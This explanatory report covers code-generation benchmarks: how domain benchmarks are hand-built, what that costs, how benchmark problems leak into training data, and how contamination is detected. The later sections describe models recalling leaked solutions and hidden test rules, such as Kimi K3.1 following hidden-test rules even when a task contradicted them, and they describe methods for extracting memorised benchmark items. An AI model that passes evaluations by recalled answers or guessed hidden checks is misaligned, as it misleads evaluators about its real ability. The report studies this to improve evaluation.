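HumanEval-XL, another translated benchmark, has different faults. In 27% of its Swift problems, an argument has the type `AnyHashable`, which accepts almost any value and so bypasses Swift's type checking. Its problems also require the string "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`.

Petrukha and colleagues wrote their own benchmark instead, with 28 problems written by one experienced Swift engineer. The tasks include comparing version numbers, running another program with arguments and building a cache with a maximum capacity. GPT-4o scored 88.9%, close to its 90.3% on HumanEval, but Qwen2.5 Coder Instruct with 7 billion parameters fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 40.0%. In 86% of the failures, the program didn't compile.

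This is good evidence that some models are much worse at Swift than their Python scores suggest, but it doesn't rank similar models reliably. The published 95% intervals are about four points either way for mid-range scores, which is roughly what 560 independent attempts (20 per problem) would give. They therefore don't seem to include the variation that would come from choosing a different 28 problems. Petrukha and colleagues explain the small number by saying that writing problems by hand is much harder than translating them.

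### Choosing and describing tasks

The papers on four domain-specific benchmarks describe the work of building them in some detail. DS-1000 covers seven Python libraries for data science. ARCADE covers data analysis in notebooks, which mix code, text and results. SciCode covers research calculations in the natural sciences, and EnvTrace covers the control of X-ray instruments.

Someone must first choose tasks that represent the domain. For *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) sampled 4,500 popular questions about the seven libraries from StackOverflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They scored the questions on usefulness, clarity, difficulty for a model, whether they included examples, and whether a program could check the answer, and kept 451. More than half of the original questions asked for an explanation rather than a program.

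Choosing good material takes someone who works in the domain, because the material that is easiest to collect is often not typical of it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, began ARCADE with public notebooks, but many were tutorials with background reading and even hints at the solution. The annotators had to remove this text because working analysts rarely write it. For *SciCode*, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) had scientists take problems from the scripts they use in their own research and seldom publish.

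The next step is to write a specification with only one interpretation. Yin and colleagues hired eight freelancers with an average of three years' experience in pandas, the library that ARCADE tests. The freelancers' 35-page guideline included instructions to write requests as they would to an AI assistant and to add detail where several answers were possible. Even so, about 45% of the requests in a small sample were under-specified. For instance, "Show the time of the day and the fare price for each airline" doesn't specify the table's layout. Earlier steps in the same notebook resolve the ambiguity in about 30% of these cases, but nearly a third of all requests remain ambiguous. Yin and colleagues wanted realistic requests, so they accepted some vagueness and compared outputs loosely instead of requiring an exact match.

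DS-1000 has a similar weakness, according to *DSCodeBench* (2025), a later data science benchmark that describes many DS-1000 prompts as vague and full of irrelevant text from the original forum posts. Realistic wording makes it harder to grade answers exactly.

A reader who doesn't know the answer can find gaps in a specification. Tian and colleagues gave each SciCode problem to a scientist from another field, who checked that the statement contained everything needed, such as the values of physical constants. But outsiders can't notice that a convention is missing if they have never heard of it. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) later found 77 places where the tests relied on an unstated convention. One problem asks for a matrix to be split into two factors. Flipping certain signs in both factors leaves their product unchanged, so either version is valid, but the prompt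 didn't say which to return and the tests accepted only one.

### Software, data and simulators

The DS-1000 annotators had to turn forum questions into runnable tasks. For each problem, they imported the right packages, created the tables or arrays that the question mentions, and fixed the name of the variable that should hold the result. They also had to choose library versions, because the same line of code can be right in one version and wrong in another. For example, `tf.math.reciprocal(A)` works only in newer versions of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Lai and colleagues used the latest versions that run on Python 3.7.10.

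Finding suitable data also takes work. ARCADE's new problems use 70 datasets that had recently been uploaded to Kaggle, a data science site. Yin and colleagues chose them by hand from a pool of 600, and the annotators checked that no older dataset had a similar structure.

Code for instrument control normally runs on real equipment, which makes it risky to test. At a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, scientists work at stations called beamlines, where time is scarce and a wrong command can damage equipment. For *EnvTrace*, van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) therefore built a simulator of one beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It accepts the same commands as the real motors, heating stage and detectors, and tracks each motor's position. It doesn't produce detector images or model exactly how a sample heats up, because checking control code doesn't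 require either. Building it took people who understood both the beamline's software and how scientists use it.

Without an environment to run the code in, a benchmark has to compare the code's text with a reference. On 116 simple beamline commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code matched the reference exactly 71.8% of the time. When van der Vleuten and colleagues ran the same code in a simulator and required the same actions with the same timing, 92.2% was correct. The text comparison had rejected about a fifth of the answers for differences such as an added comment or a changed variable name.

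### Reference solutions and tests

Reference solutions can come from existing code, but someone still has to make them run and check that they are correct. Lai and colleagues took theirs from highly rated StackOverflow answers, edited them to fit the new environment and corrected the errors they noticed. For EnvTrace, two scientists worked on the solutions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran every one in the simulator. Many requests could reasonably be read in more than one way, so they usually wrote several reference solutions for each.

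In scientific code, a faulty reference can run without errors, so someone has to redo the physics or mathematics to find the mistake. One SciCode problem involves a formula for rotating a set of functions, and its reference had a minus sign where a plus sign belonged. Hu and colleagues found 33 cases in which the stored answer was wrong for a scientific reason like this.

Writing tests takes as much specialist knowledge as writing solutions. DS-1000 averages only 1.6 test cases per problem, against 7.7 for HumanEval, partly because the input may be a whole table or a trained classifier instead of a number. To compensate, the annotators added rules about the code itself to 19.4% of the problems, such as forbidding a loop where the question asks for a fast built-in operation. Lai and colleagues then read 2,800 programs that a Codex model had written for 70 of the problems. They found that 1.8%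 of the programs the benchmark accepted were wrong and 0.5% of those it rejected were right. A few tests can be enough if experts choose them carefully, at least for the models of 2022.

For SciCode, the scientists also wrote tests that reproduce published or theoretical results. One checks that a simulation of the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple mathematical model of a magnet, loses its magnetism at the known temperature. A test like this checks the science as well as the arithmetic, but only someone who knows the expected result can write it.

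A careless choice of input can make a test nearly useless. In another SciCode problem, the program builds a set of vectors step by step, and the test requires six. The matrix and the starting vector were both symmetric, which confined the calculation to four dimensions, so it broke down before the sixth step. Hu and colleagues replaced the starting vector with an asymmetric one.

### Tasks with more than one right output

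Correct numerical programs rarely agree to the last digit, so Lai and colleagues accepted answers close to the expected one and had experts set the tolerance for each problem. Two SciCode problems had tests so strict that ordinary rounding error made every correct program fail. Another test depended on one particular sequence of random numbers, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with a check that the program's average energy for a helium atom is close to the known value.

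Many StackOverflow questions about Matplotlib, a plotting library, include a picture of the desired chart. The code models of 2022 couldn't take images as input, so the DS-1000 annotators had to rewrite these questions in words and code. When a question doesn't specify details such as colours, many different charts are correct, and a test has to ignore those details but still reject a chart that shows the wrong thing.

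EnvTrace runs the model's code and a reference solution in the simulator, records every change in the instrument's state, and aligns the two records instead of comparing outputs. For tasks without heating, 80% of the score comes from the share of changes that match and 20% from timing. For tasks with heating, 20% also depends on how closely the temperature follows the reference.

Even this method penalises valid alternatives. One task is to measure a grid of points on a sample, and the reference solution finishes each column before moving to the next. GPT-5 wrote a zigzag scan, which covers the grid with less motor movement, and scored 65%. Athene-v2, an open model, confused relative with absolute positions, so its scan went to the wrong places, but it scored only 12 points lower, at 53%.

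Van der Vleuten and colleagues asked two beamline scientists to solve the 20 complex tasks, which involve loops and conditions, for comparison with the models. The scientists averaged 93.5% and 84.6%. Under a strict rule that requires the same sequence of changes, they passed 55% and 40% of the tasks, while the best model passed 60%. Most of the mismatches came from ambiguous requests. After a series of measurements, for example, one person may leave the sample where it is and another may return it to the start. A score well below 100% on this benchmark can therefore match an expert's, and finding this out required experts to take the test.

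### Second experts and later repairs

All four teams had somebody check the work. At least three people who knew the library reviewed each DS-1000 problem. In ARCADE, another annotator and then the lead author read every newly written notebook. SciCode had the most extensive review. At least two scientists from the same field checked each problem, then the outsider read it, and finally GPT-4 tried to solve it so that the scientists could study its mistakes.

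SciCode's tests still contained many errors two years later. Hu and colleagues examined all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, of which 192 caused correct programs to fail. Recognising 78% of those 192 took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics. SciCode counts a problem as solved only if every step passes, so just one of these defects can make a correct solution fail, and 91% of the problems had at least one.

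After the repairs, 12 recent models solved between 69% and 92% of whole problems, up from between 9% and 27%. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth, but in most cases each model had only one run, so small differences mean little. The same team found the defects, repaired them and reviewed the repairs, so some corrections may help models too much. But the team also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient, and published the reason for every change.

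The audit succeeded where the original checks had failed, probably because the reviewers derived each answer again instead of reading the existing one, and because a further pass was then made to try to refute every defect they had reported. Checking a scientific benchmark this way takes nearly as much work as solving it a second time.

Software also changes after a benchmark comes out. Hu and colleagues ran every program with two different sets of versions of NumPy and SciPy, the standard numerical libraries, and counted it as correct if it passed with either. For each model, 7 to 9 of the 287 steps, or about 3%, passed only because of this rule. Without it, a model would lose points for writing code that suits a different version. Freezing the libraries, as DS-1000 does, keeps scores comparable over time, but the benchmark gradually becomes less like the code people write now. Someone has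 to keep weighing these problems, and the people who wrote the tasks may have moved on to other work.

### An illustrative estimate for 150 tasks

Two of the teams published working times. Lai and colleagues report that five computer science students spent about 1,200 hours on DS-1000, from choosing the questions to the final review. That is 1.2 hours for each of the 1,000 problems. However, the team made 549 of the problems by altering the other 451, mainly to stop models from answering from memory. Counting only the 451 originals, the average is 2.7 hours per problem.

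Yin and colleagues report that each of ARCADE's 660 new problems took 13 minutes to write, or about 143 hours in all, not counting review. The annotators were the three best of the eight freelancers and had already practised on existing notebooks.

The table below gives an illustrative estimate of what it takes to write a benchmark of 150 tasks in a specialised domain. All its inputs are assumed rather than measured. The estimate also assumes that the domain's software already runs on an ordinary computer, that specialists do all the work, and that each task needs a reference solution of perhaps 10 to 30 lines.

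| Step | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | 300 candidates at 10 minutes each, half rejected | 50 |
| Write specifications | 40 minutes per task | 100 |
| Set up libraries and data | 40 hours once, then 10 minutes per task | 65 |
| Write reference solutions | 1 hour per task | 150 |
| Write tests | 1 hour per task | 150 |
| Review by another expert | 40 minutes per task | 100 |
| Repair after review | 50 tasks at 1 hour each | 50 |
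| **Total** | | **665** |

The total is about 4.4 hours per task, so 150 tasks would take one person nearly 17 weeks of full-time work. At an assumed $75 an hour, the work would cost about $50,000. Halving or doubling every figure except the 40 fixed hours gives a range of about 350 to 1,290 hours. At 2.7 hours per task, DS-1000's rate for original problems, 150 tasks would take about 400 hours, which is near the lower end. A lower figure is plausible for DS-1000 because StackOverflow supplied both the questions and most of the answers. The estimate doesn't include upkeep or an audit as thorough as SciCode's, where every answer is derived again.

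Making the benchmark larger reduces the time per task only slightly. Under the same assumptions, 1,500 tasks take 6,290 hours, or 4.2 hours per task, because only the 40 fixed hours are spread over more tasks. A larger benchmark helps more when the domain needs a simulator. If one engineer spent 12 weeks on the simulator, the total for 150 tasks would rise by 480 hours to 1,145, and a larger benchmark would spread those extra hours over more tasks.

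Little of this work carries over to another domain, though. A pandas specialist can't say at what temperature a model magnet should change, and a beamline simulator can't be used to test medical software. Closely related domains can share some of the work. Van der Vleuten and colleagues expect their simulator to adapt easily to other beamlines, since many use the same control software. Even switching programming languages takes new work, because each language has its own build system and testing tools, as Yang and colleagues point out. MultiPL-E could spread its work over many languages so well because the problems and expected answers already existed.

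### Whether hand curation is impractical

People have written many benchmarks by hand outside a few popular kinds of programming, so the unqualified claim that this is impractical is wrong. That claim is one argument for evaluating models without hand-made references.

| Benchmark | Domain | Size | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | data science libraries | 1,000 problems | five computer science students |
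| ARCADE | data analysis in notebooks | 1,082 problems | eight hired freelancers |
| SciCode | natural sciences | 80 problems in 338 steps | scientists, 18 of them credited as data curators |
| EnvTrace | X-ray instrument control | 116 simple and 20 complex tasks | two scientists with a language model |
| SwiftEval | Swift programming | 28 problems | one software engineer |
| MHPP | harder Python functions | 210 problems | 12 annotators with a master's or doctoral degree |

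Other examples include BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks that call functions from many libraries, and the benchmarks for medical coding, bioinformatics and high-performance computing that *SciCodePile* (2026) lists. None of these required the budget of a large AI company. The five students spent 1,200 hours on DS-1000, or six working weeks each, which a university group can manage.

The benchmarks with over a thousand problems cover common Python libraries, where forum questions, public notebooks and experienced freelancers are plentiful. Where these are lacking, benchmarks have only 136, 80 or 28 problems, which makes differences between similar models hard to tell from chance. Quality is also uneven. SciCode, for example, has 192 harmful defects. An organisation that wants reliable benchmarks in dozens of specialised domains would need scarce experts in each, both to write the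 problems and to repair them.

A benchmark written this way also doesn't stay hard for long. In 2024, the best model that Tian and colleagues tested solved 12.3% of SciCode's problems when it had background notes written by scientists. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.2% of the repaired problems with the same notes, in a somewhat easier set-up where each step can use the reference solutions to earlier ones. Without the notes, GPT-5.5's score drops from 90.6% to 65.6%. That leaves some room for better models to improve, but once they score nearly as high without the notes, scientists will have to write new problems, unless programs or language models can do part of the work.

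## How benchmark problems leak into training data

Benchmarks also need new problems when the old ones end up in a model's training data. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's problems, solutions or tests in that data. A contaminated model may pass a task by recalling the answer instead of working it out, and the test results are the same either way.

### Routes into the training data

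Benchmark problems leak most directly when the benchmark file itself enters the training data. HumanEval's file is on GitHub, which supplies much of the code that models learn from. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training set of 211 billion tokens, about an eighth of which comes from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed GitHub code.

Other people then copy and adapt the file. HumanEval+ repeats all 164 specifications, and HumanEval-X and MultiPL-E translate them into other programming languages. A developer who removes the Python originals from a training set may leave the translations in. Savenkov (2026), in *CIDR*, searched private companies' code for benchmark solutions, including Rust translations and task sets derived from MBPP, before training a small model on that code.

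Solutions are also posted separately from the benchmark, like the Codeforces answers that Chen and colleagues found on GitHub. SWE-bench's solutions were public before the benchmark existed, because the open-source projects had already published their fixes.

Benchmark problems can also leak, less obviously, through synthetic training sets. Developers have language models write thousands of programming exercises, and a model may reproduce or lightly reword a benchmark problem from its own training data. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) checked about 10,000 exercises from one such set, KodCode, before training on them. One exercise is to write a function `select_words(s, n)` that picks out words by their number of consonants and keeps them in order. HumanEval's item 117 is the same task with the same function name, and both use "Mary had a little lamb" as an example.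 The two reference solutions differ, so a search for copied code would miss the match.

Shibaev and colleagues set aside 156 exercises. These include uncertain matches and common elementary exercises, so probably fewer than 156 are real leaks. Another group's published code for loading the same data has no such filter, although this doesn't prove that the group trained on the overlapping exercises.

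### Why a small, fixed, public set is exposed

Fan and colleagues count about 68 tokens per HumanEval prompt, so all 164 prompts total about 11,000. The training dataset MixtureVitae is about 19 million times larger, so a copy of the whole benchmark is easy to overlook, and one copy exposes every problem. Popular benchmarks exist in many copies, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Developers usually remove exact duplicates, but Nguyen and colleagues deliberately kept near-duplicates from different sources because they add variety.

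A fixed benchmark also leaks more as it ages. HumanEval's problems haven't changed since 2021, so copies have had more time to spread into the training data of each new model. OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark files and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find a file and exclude it from training. These measures don't help once someone reposts the problems without the password or marker. New problems help only until they leak too.

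### Searching the training data

Researchers usually search for leaked problems by looking for runs of 13 tokens that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. Nguyen and colleagues lowercased all the text, removed common English words, and stored every 13-token run from the test problems. They flagged a training document if it contained at least three of the stored runs and these made up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-token runs.

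Of 345.7 million documents, the scan flagged 341,554 for HumanEval and 303,558 for MBPP. It flagged only 230 for GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The HumanEval figure comes to more than 2,000 documents per problem, which is too many to be copies of the benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that large code collections naturally contain snippets of common programming problems. They don't print any matched passages, but a standard way to test for prime numbers shows how this could happen:

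`for i in range(2, n): if n % i == 0: return False`

This line has 19 tokens, counting each name, number and symbol as one. A benchmark solution containing it could match programs written by thousands of people who had never seen the benchmark.

To check whether the matches had helped their 1.7-billion-parameter model, Nguyen and colleagues removed every MBPP problem that shared at least one run of text with the training data, which left 331 of 500. The model scored 38% on both the full and reduced sets, so it must also have solved about 38% of the 169 removed problems, and it had probably not memorised them. They didn't repeat the check for HumanEval, which had the most flagged documents.

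Savenkov's stricter rule removed 907 files, each of which shared at least one 13-token run with a benchmark solution. Common idioms probably explain most of these matches as well, because the companies had never published this code and their programmers had little reason to paste HumanEval answers into it.

The 13-token search also misses real leaks. Renaming a variable or rewording a sentence can break a matching run of tokens, and a solution translated into another language shares few such runs with the original.

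Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, compare the meaning of tasks instead. Their method sorts each pair of a benchmark task and a training task into one of four groups:

| Relation | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | return the largest number in a list | find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | return the largest number in a list | return the largest number and its position |
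| Shared logic | return the longest string, with a rule for ties | print the longest string |
| Unrelated | reverse a string | find the shortest path in a graph |

TRACER first uses a language model to rewrite every task description in one format that states the goal, input, output and constraints. A second program then converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. TRACER treats pairs at 0.6 or below as unrelated and pairs at 0.9 or above as identical, and a language model judges the pairs in between. Finally, a language model removes trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because these are common in beginners' courses.

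Di and colleagues tested the method on 540 pairs that two of them had labelled by hand. The benchmark tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, and the training tasks from three public sets of programming exercises. To compare the method with older ones, they counted the first three relations as contamination. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were contaminated, recall is the share of contaminated pairs that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

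| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Text and program similarity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Asking GPT-5 whether the task is contaminated | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| TRACER with GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The comparison probably favours TRACER, because 128 of the 265 contaminated pairs share only logic, and the older methods mostly look for closer matches. It is debatable whether shared logic should count as a leak, since a student who practises a similar question before an exam has learned something. Without the trivial-task filter, the F1 score for sorting pairs into the four groups fell from 0.91 to 0.74.

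TRACER requires access to the training data. It also needs more computation as that data grows, since a language model has to rewrite every description and judge the uncertain pairs. The 540 pairs came from a pool that Di and colleagues had already selected for similarity, so the share of contaminated pairs among them can't be used to estimate how contaminated the three training sets are.

### Testing a model when its training data is secret

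Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. One test gives the model the first half of a benchmark problem and checks whether it can write the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) points out that a model may succeed for other reasons, because it has already been given half the problem. For example, HumanEval's prime-number problem begins "Return true if a given number is prime", and many programmers would guess that the sentence continues "and false otherwise". An unusually low prediction error on the benchmark's text is also a weak sign, because conventional text is easy to predict.

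Another test is to rewrite the problems and measure how far the score falls. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

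A drop like this can have causes other than leakage. The new version may be harder, or the developer may have trained the model on many similar tasks but not on the benchmark's own. The test also can't show which problems leaked, and a model that remembers a solution well enough to adapt it may score almost as well on the new version.

### Letting a model write past its answer

In November 2026, the same researchers, from Xinxu AI and GAIR, published a test in which no part of the leaked problem appears in the prompt. They ran it on four public base models, meaning models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each HumanEval prompt contained three solved problems and one unsolved problem. A harness normally cuts off the output once the answer is complete, but the researchers removed every stopping rule and let the model continue up to 1,024 tokens, four times for each problem.

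Some of the models then wrote out other HumanEval problems. After answering item 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote items 67 to 70 in order, each with its specification and reference solution. Its text for item 67 contains the original's misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the same item with the same misspelling. The order and the misspelling are strong evidence that these models learned from the benchmark file or a close copy of it.

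The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced its whole specification and whole reference solution together. They ignored differences in spacing and capital letters but accepted no paraphrases or renamed variables. They also excluded different programs that passed the tests and problems already in the prompt. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 158 HumanEval problems (96.3%), MiMo 121 (73.8%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 15 (9.1%) and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 11 (6.7%).

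Even an exact match can occur without leakage. WinoGrande, one of 20 benchmarks in the study, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having read it before, and 13% to 14% of the set was counted as leaked for each of the four models. The researchers therefore don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage. HumanEval problems don't come in such pairs, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

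The test can also miss leaks. A model may have learned a problem and still not write it out within the token limit, so finding no matches doesn't prove that the benchmark was absent from the training data. Small benchmarks don't always leak. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, but no complete problem and answer from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

### Why HumanEval+ and MBPP appear to leak less

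The same models have much lower leak rates on HumanEval+ and MBPP. The table gives the share of problem descriptions that ERNIE reproduced and the share of full matches. For a full match, ERNIE also had to reproduce the reference solution and, for MBPP, the tests in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Description | Full match | Output limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 98.2% | 96.3% | 1,024 |
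| HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 6.1% | 1,024 |
| MBPP | 25.4% | 9.2% | 256 |
| MBPP+ | 44.7% | 7.4% | 1,024 |

HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval, and ERNIE reproduced nearly all of their descriptions. Its full-match rate is only 6.1% because Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions, and the study compares each output with the benchmark's own version. ERNIE probably learned the 2021 solutions, which no longer match, so the low rate doesn't make HumanEval+ a safe substitute for HumanEval. Similarly, MiMo reproduced 72.0% of the descriptions but had a full-match rate of 7.9%.

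On MBPP, the models could write only 256 tokens, and they used some of them to answer the current problem. With 1,024 tokens on MBPP+, ERNIE reproduced a much larger share of the descriptions, so the shorter limit probably kept some leaks from showing up. The two sets also contain different selections of problems, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Even on MBPP+, ERNIE reproduced less than half of the descriptions, which suggests that MBPP was less common in its training data than HumanEval. The other three models reproduced fewer than 5% of the descriptions in either set.

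### Marking every leaked problem wrong

The researchers then recalculated each model's score, marking every leaked problem wrong and keeping the total number of problems unchanged. They call this the Anti-Hack score. The last column below shows a different calculation, which leaves out the leaked problems.

| Base model | HumanEval score | Leaked problems marked wrong | Leaked problems left out |
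|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100.00% | 3.66% | 100% of 6 problems |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.78% | 25.76% | about 98% of 43 |
| Hy3-preview | 88.72% | 82.62% | about 89% of 153 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.37% | 67.84% | about 75% of 149 |

ERNIE's adjusted score of 3.66% is the share of HumanEval problems that had not leaked into its training data, six out of 164, all of which it solved. The adjustment assumes the worst case, that the model could solve none of the leaked problems without having seen them. The score is therefore a lower bound, and ERNIE could score anywhere from 3.66% to 100% on a clean copy of HumanEval.

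The adjusted score is a lower bound only if the test found every leak. On HumanEval+, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score only from 84.76% to 78.66%, although the model reproduced almost every description. If the researchers had treated a reproduced description as enough evidence of a leak, the score would have fallen to 1.22%.

Leaving out the leaked problems gives a more natural estimate, but it assumes that leaked and unleaked problems are equally hard and that the model had not seen the rest. MiMo's 98% on the remaining 43 problems might mean that it can solve nearly all such problems, or that it had memorised those 43 as well.

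The adjustment lowers ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. MiMo's average drops from 80.01 to 75.03, and HumanEval accounts for nearly three-quarters of that loss. DeepSeek and Hy3 lose 1.5 and 1.3 points, and over a third of each loss comes from the false alarms on WinoGrande. ERNIE's lead might therefore depend on leaked problems, but its fall to last place doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four.

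### Recalled fixes and hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified leaks in a different way, because much of the relevant text is ordinary project history. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

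In a February 2026 report, OpenAI describes testing whether three models could recall benchmark tasks: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the developers' fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce what it had memorized, and could vary the prompts and write the opening words of the model's reply. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model produced, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much itself. OpenAI reviewed the strongest cases by hand, including the examples it published.

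All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many, and the three published examples aren't equally strong evidence. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of the description and wrote the two lines that the developers had added. But it put them a few lines too early, and that part of the description had already made the fix fairly obvious.

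Claude quoted a comment and the code below it word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The developers' fix deleted those lines, so they were in the old code that a model receives with the task. The example shows that Claude remembered Astropy's source code but is weak evidence that it remembered the fix. Remembering source code could matter more in an evaluation that asks a model to rebuild existing code.

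The same examination of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Hidden tests can leak as well. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts at Terminal-Bench included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while none of the earlier Kimi K3's attempts did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the original rule.

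*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated its experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each voice, though the task specifies none. An automatic judge counted the cases and may have included some lucky guesses, but K3 would have had similar luck.

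### What a leak proves about ability

If a model writes out a benchmark problem and its solution unprompted, its score on that problem is no longer good evidence of skill, though it might still have been able to solve the problem without having seen it. Someone defending a high score on HumanEval, for example, can argue that the benchmark asks for short, simple functions and that a capable model would solve nearly all of them anyway.

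Some evidence supports this reply. Nguyen and colleagues' model did no better on the MBPP problems that matched its training data than on the rest. They also trained a model without three data sources that held 90% of the documents flagged for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and its MMLU score didn't change. Despite its leaks, ERNIE had the best MATH-500 score of the four base models, at 74.6% against 69.2% for Hy3. It had reproduced only 2% of the MATH-500 questions.

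DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret. It solved about 14 of its 15 leaked HumanEval problems, or 93%, but only 75% of the others. Memorization may have helped, or the leaked problems may be easier, since a model is more likely to reproduce a short, obvious solution exactly.

Leaks also make comparisons between models unreliable. ERNIE scores almost 24 points higher than DeepSeek on HumanEval. Even if both models could solve most of the problems unaided, the leaks make it impossible to tell how much of that gap is skill.

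The reply is weakest for hard tasks and for tests that require details missing from the specification. A skilled programmer who had never seen Django's later versions would be unlikely to guess the name `edit_only`. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, about as much as the best score rose in the six months before OpenAI's report.

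## Building benchmarks with less labour while keeping a reference

Replacing leaked problems by hand takes as much skilled labour as writing the first set. Several teams have cut that labour and still kept an oracle. This approach is the main alternative to evaluating models without references. The teams take the right answers from programming contests, software projects' existing tests, a language model, or a finished program that anyone can run.

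### Fresh contest problems

Contest sites publish new problems every week. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses scrapers to collect problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, including each problem's statement, contest date and, where the site provides them, tests and correct solutions. Its first version has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. All but nine of the problems come from AtCoder and LeetCode.

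AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, but LeetCode doesn't, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate inputs within each LeetCode problem's stated limits. They also collected some of the tests that submissions had failed on LeetCode's own grader.

People still have to decide which problems a program can grade. LiveCodeBench leaves out the hardest problems and those that include images, have several right answers or ask for a data structure. For quality, it relies on the thousands of contestants who have tried each problem. Their attempts probably exposed unclear statements, but they are weaker evidence that the tests are good. CodeContests accepted many wrong programs when it had about 12 tests per problem, and LiveCodeBench's generated inputs could miss special cases in the same way.

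Contest dates help researchers avoid contamination by scoring a model only on problems released after its training data ends. GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which is its stated cutoff, and a DeepSeek model did much worse on those from September 2023 onwards. The models had probably seen the older problems in training, since a rise in difficulty would have lowered both scores in the same month.

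Using only problems published after a model's training data ends makes its score less precise. The benchmark's first version grew by about 39 problems a month, so a model whose training data ended three months ago has only about 118 usable problems. At a score of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is then about nine points either way. Filtering by date also rules out only training on the exact problems, and the model may still have trained on thousands of similar ones.

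### Tasks mined from repositories

Open-source projects also provide problems with known dates and existing tests. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the method of collecting merged pull requests (proposed changes that the developers accepted) that resolve an issue and also change the project's tests. Filtering about 90,000 pull requests produced the first set of 2,294 tasks.

Getting an old copy of a project to run takes the most labour. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that one earlier benchmark needed more than 200 hours of manual set-up and that another took 68 expert annotators about a year. They replaced this work with an agent called RepoLaunch, which reads the project's instructions, installs the libraries and runs the tests until they pass. A second agent checks the result. Old projects often break with newer libraries, so the agent's package server offers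 only versions that existed when the code was written.

The pipeline then runs the tests with and without the developers' fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing and repeated runs give the same results. The pipeline produced 1,319 Python tasks from 93 repositories, all from issues opened since January 2024, and the team planned to add more every month.

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to C and C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Rust, with 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories. The table shows what happened to its C and C++ candidates.

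| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Issues with a linked pull request | 2,200 |
| A language model judges the description reliable | 997 |
| The agent builds the project | 822 |
| The agent finds working test commands | 710 |
| The fix makes a failing test pass | 253 |

About 11% of candidates survived, ranging from 10% for C# to 20% for Go. Low yields matter little when GitHub has so many candidates and discarding them uses computing time instead of labour. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages, with no manual verification.

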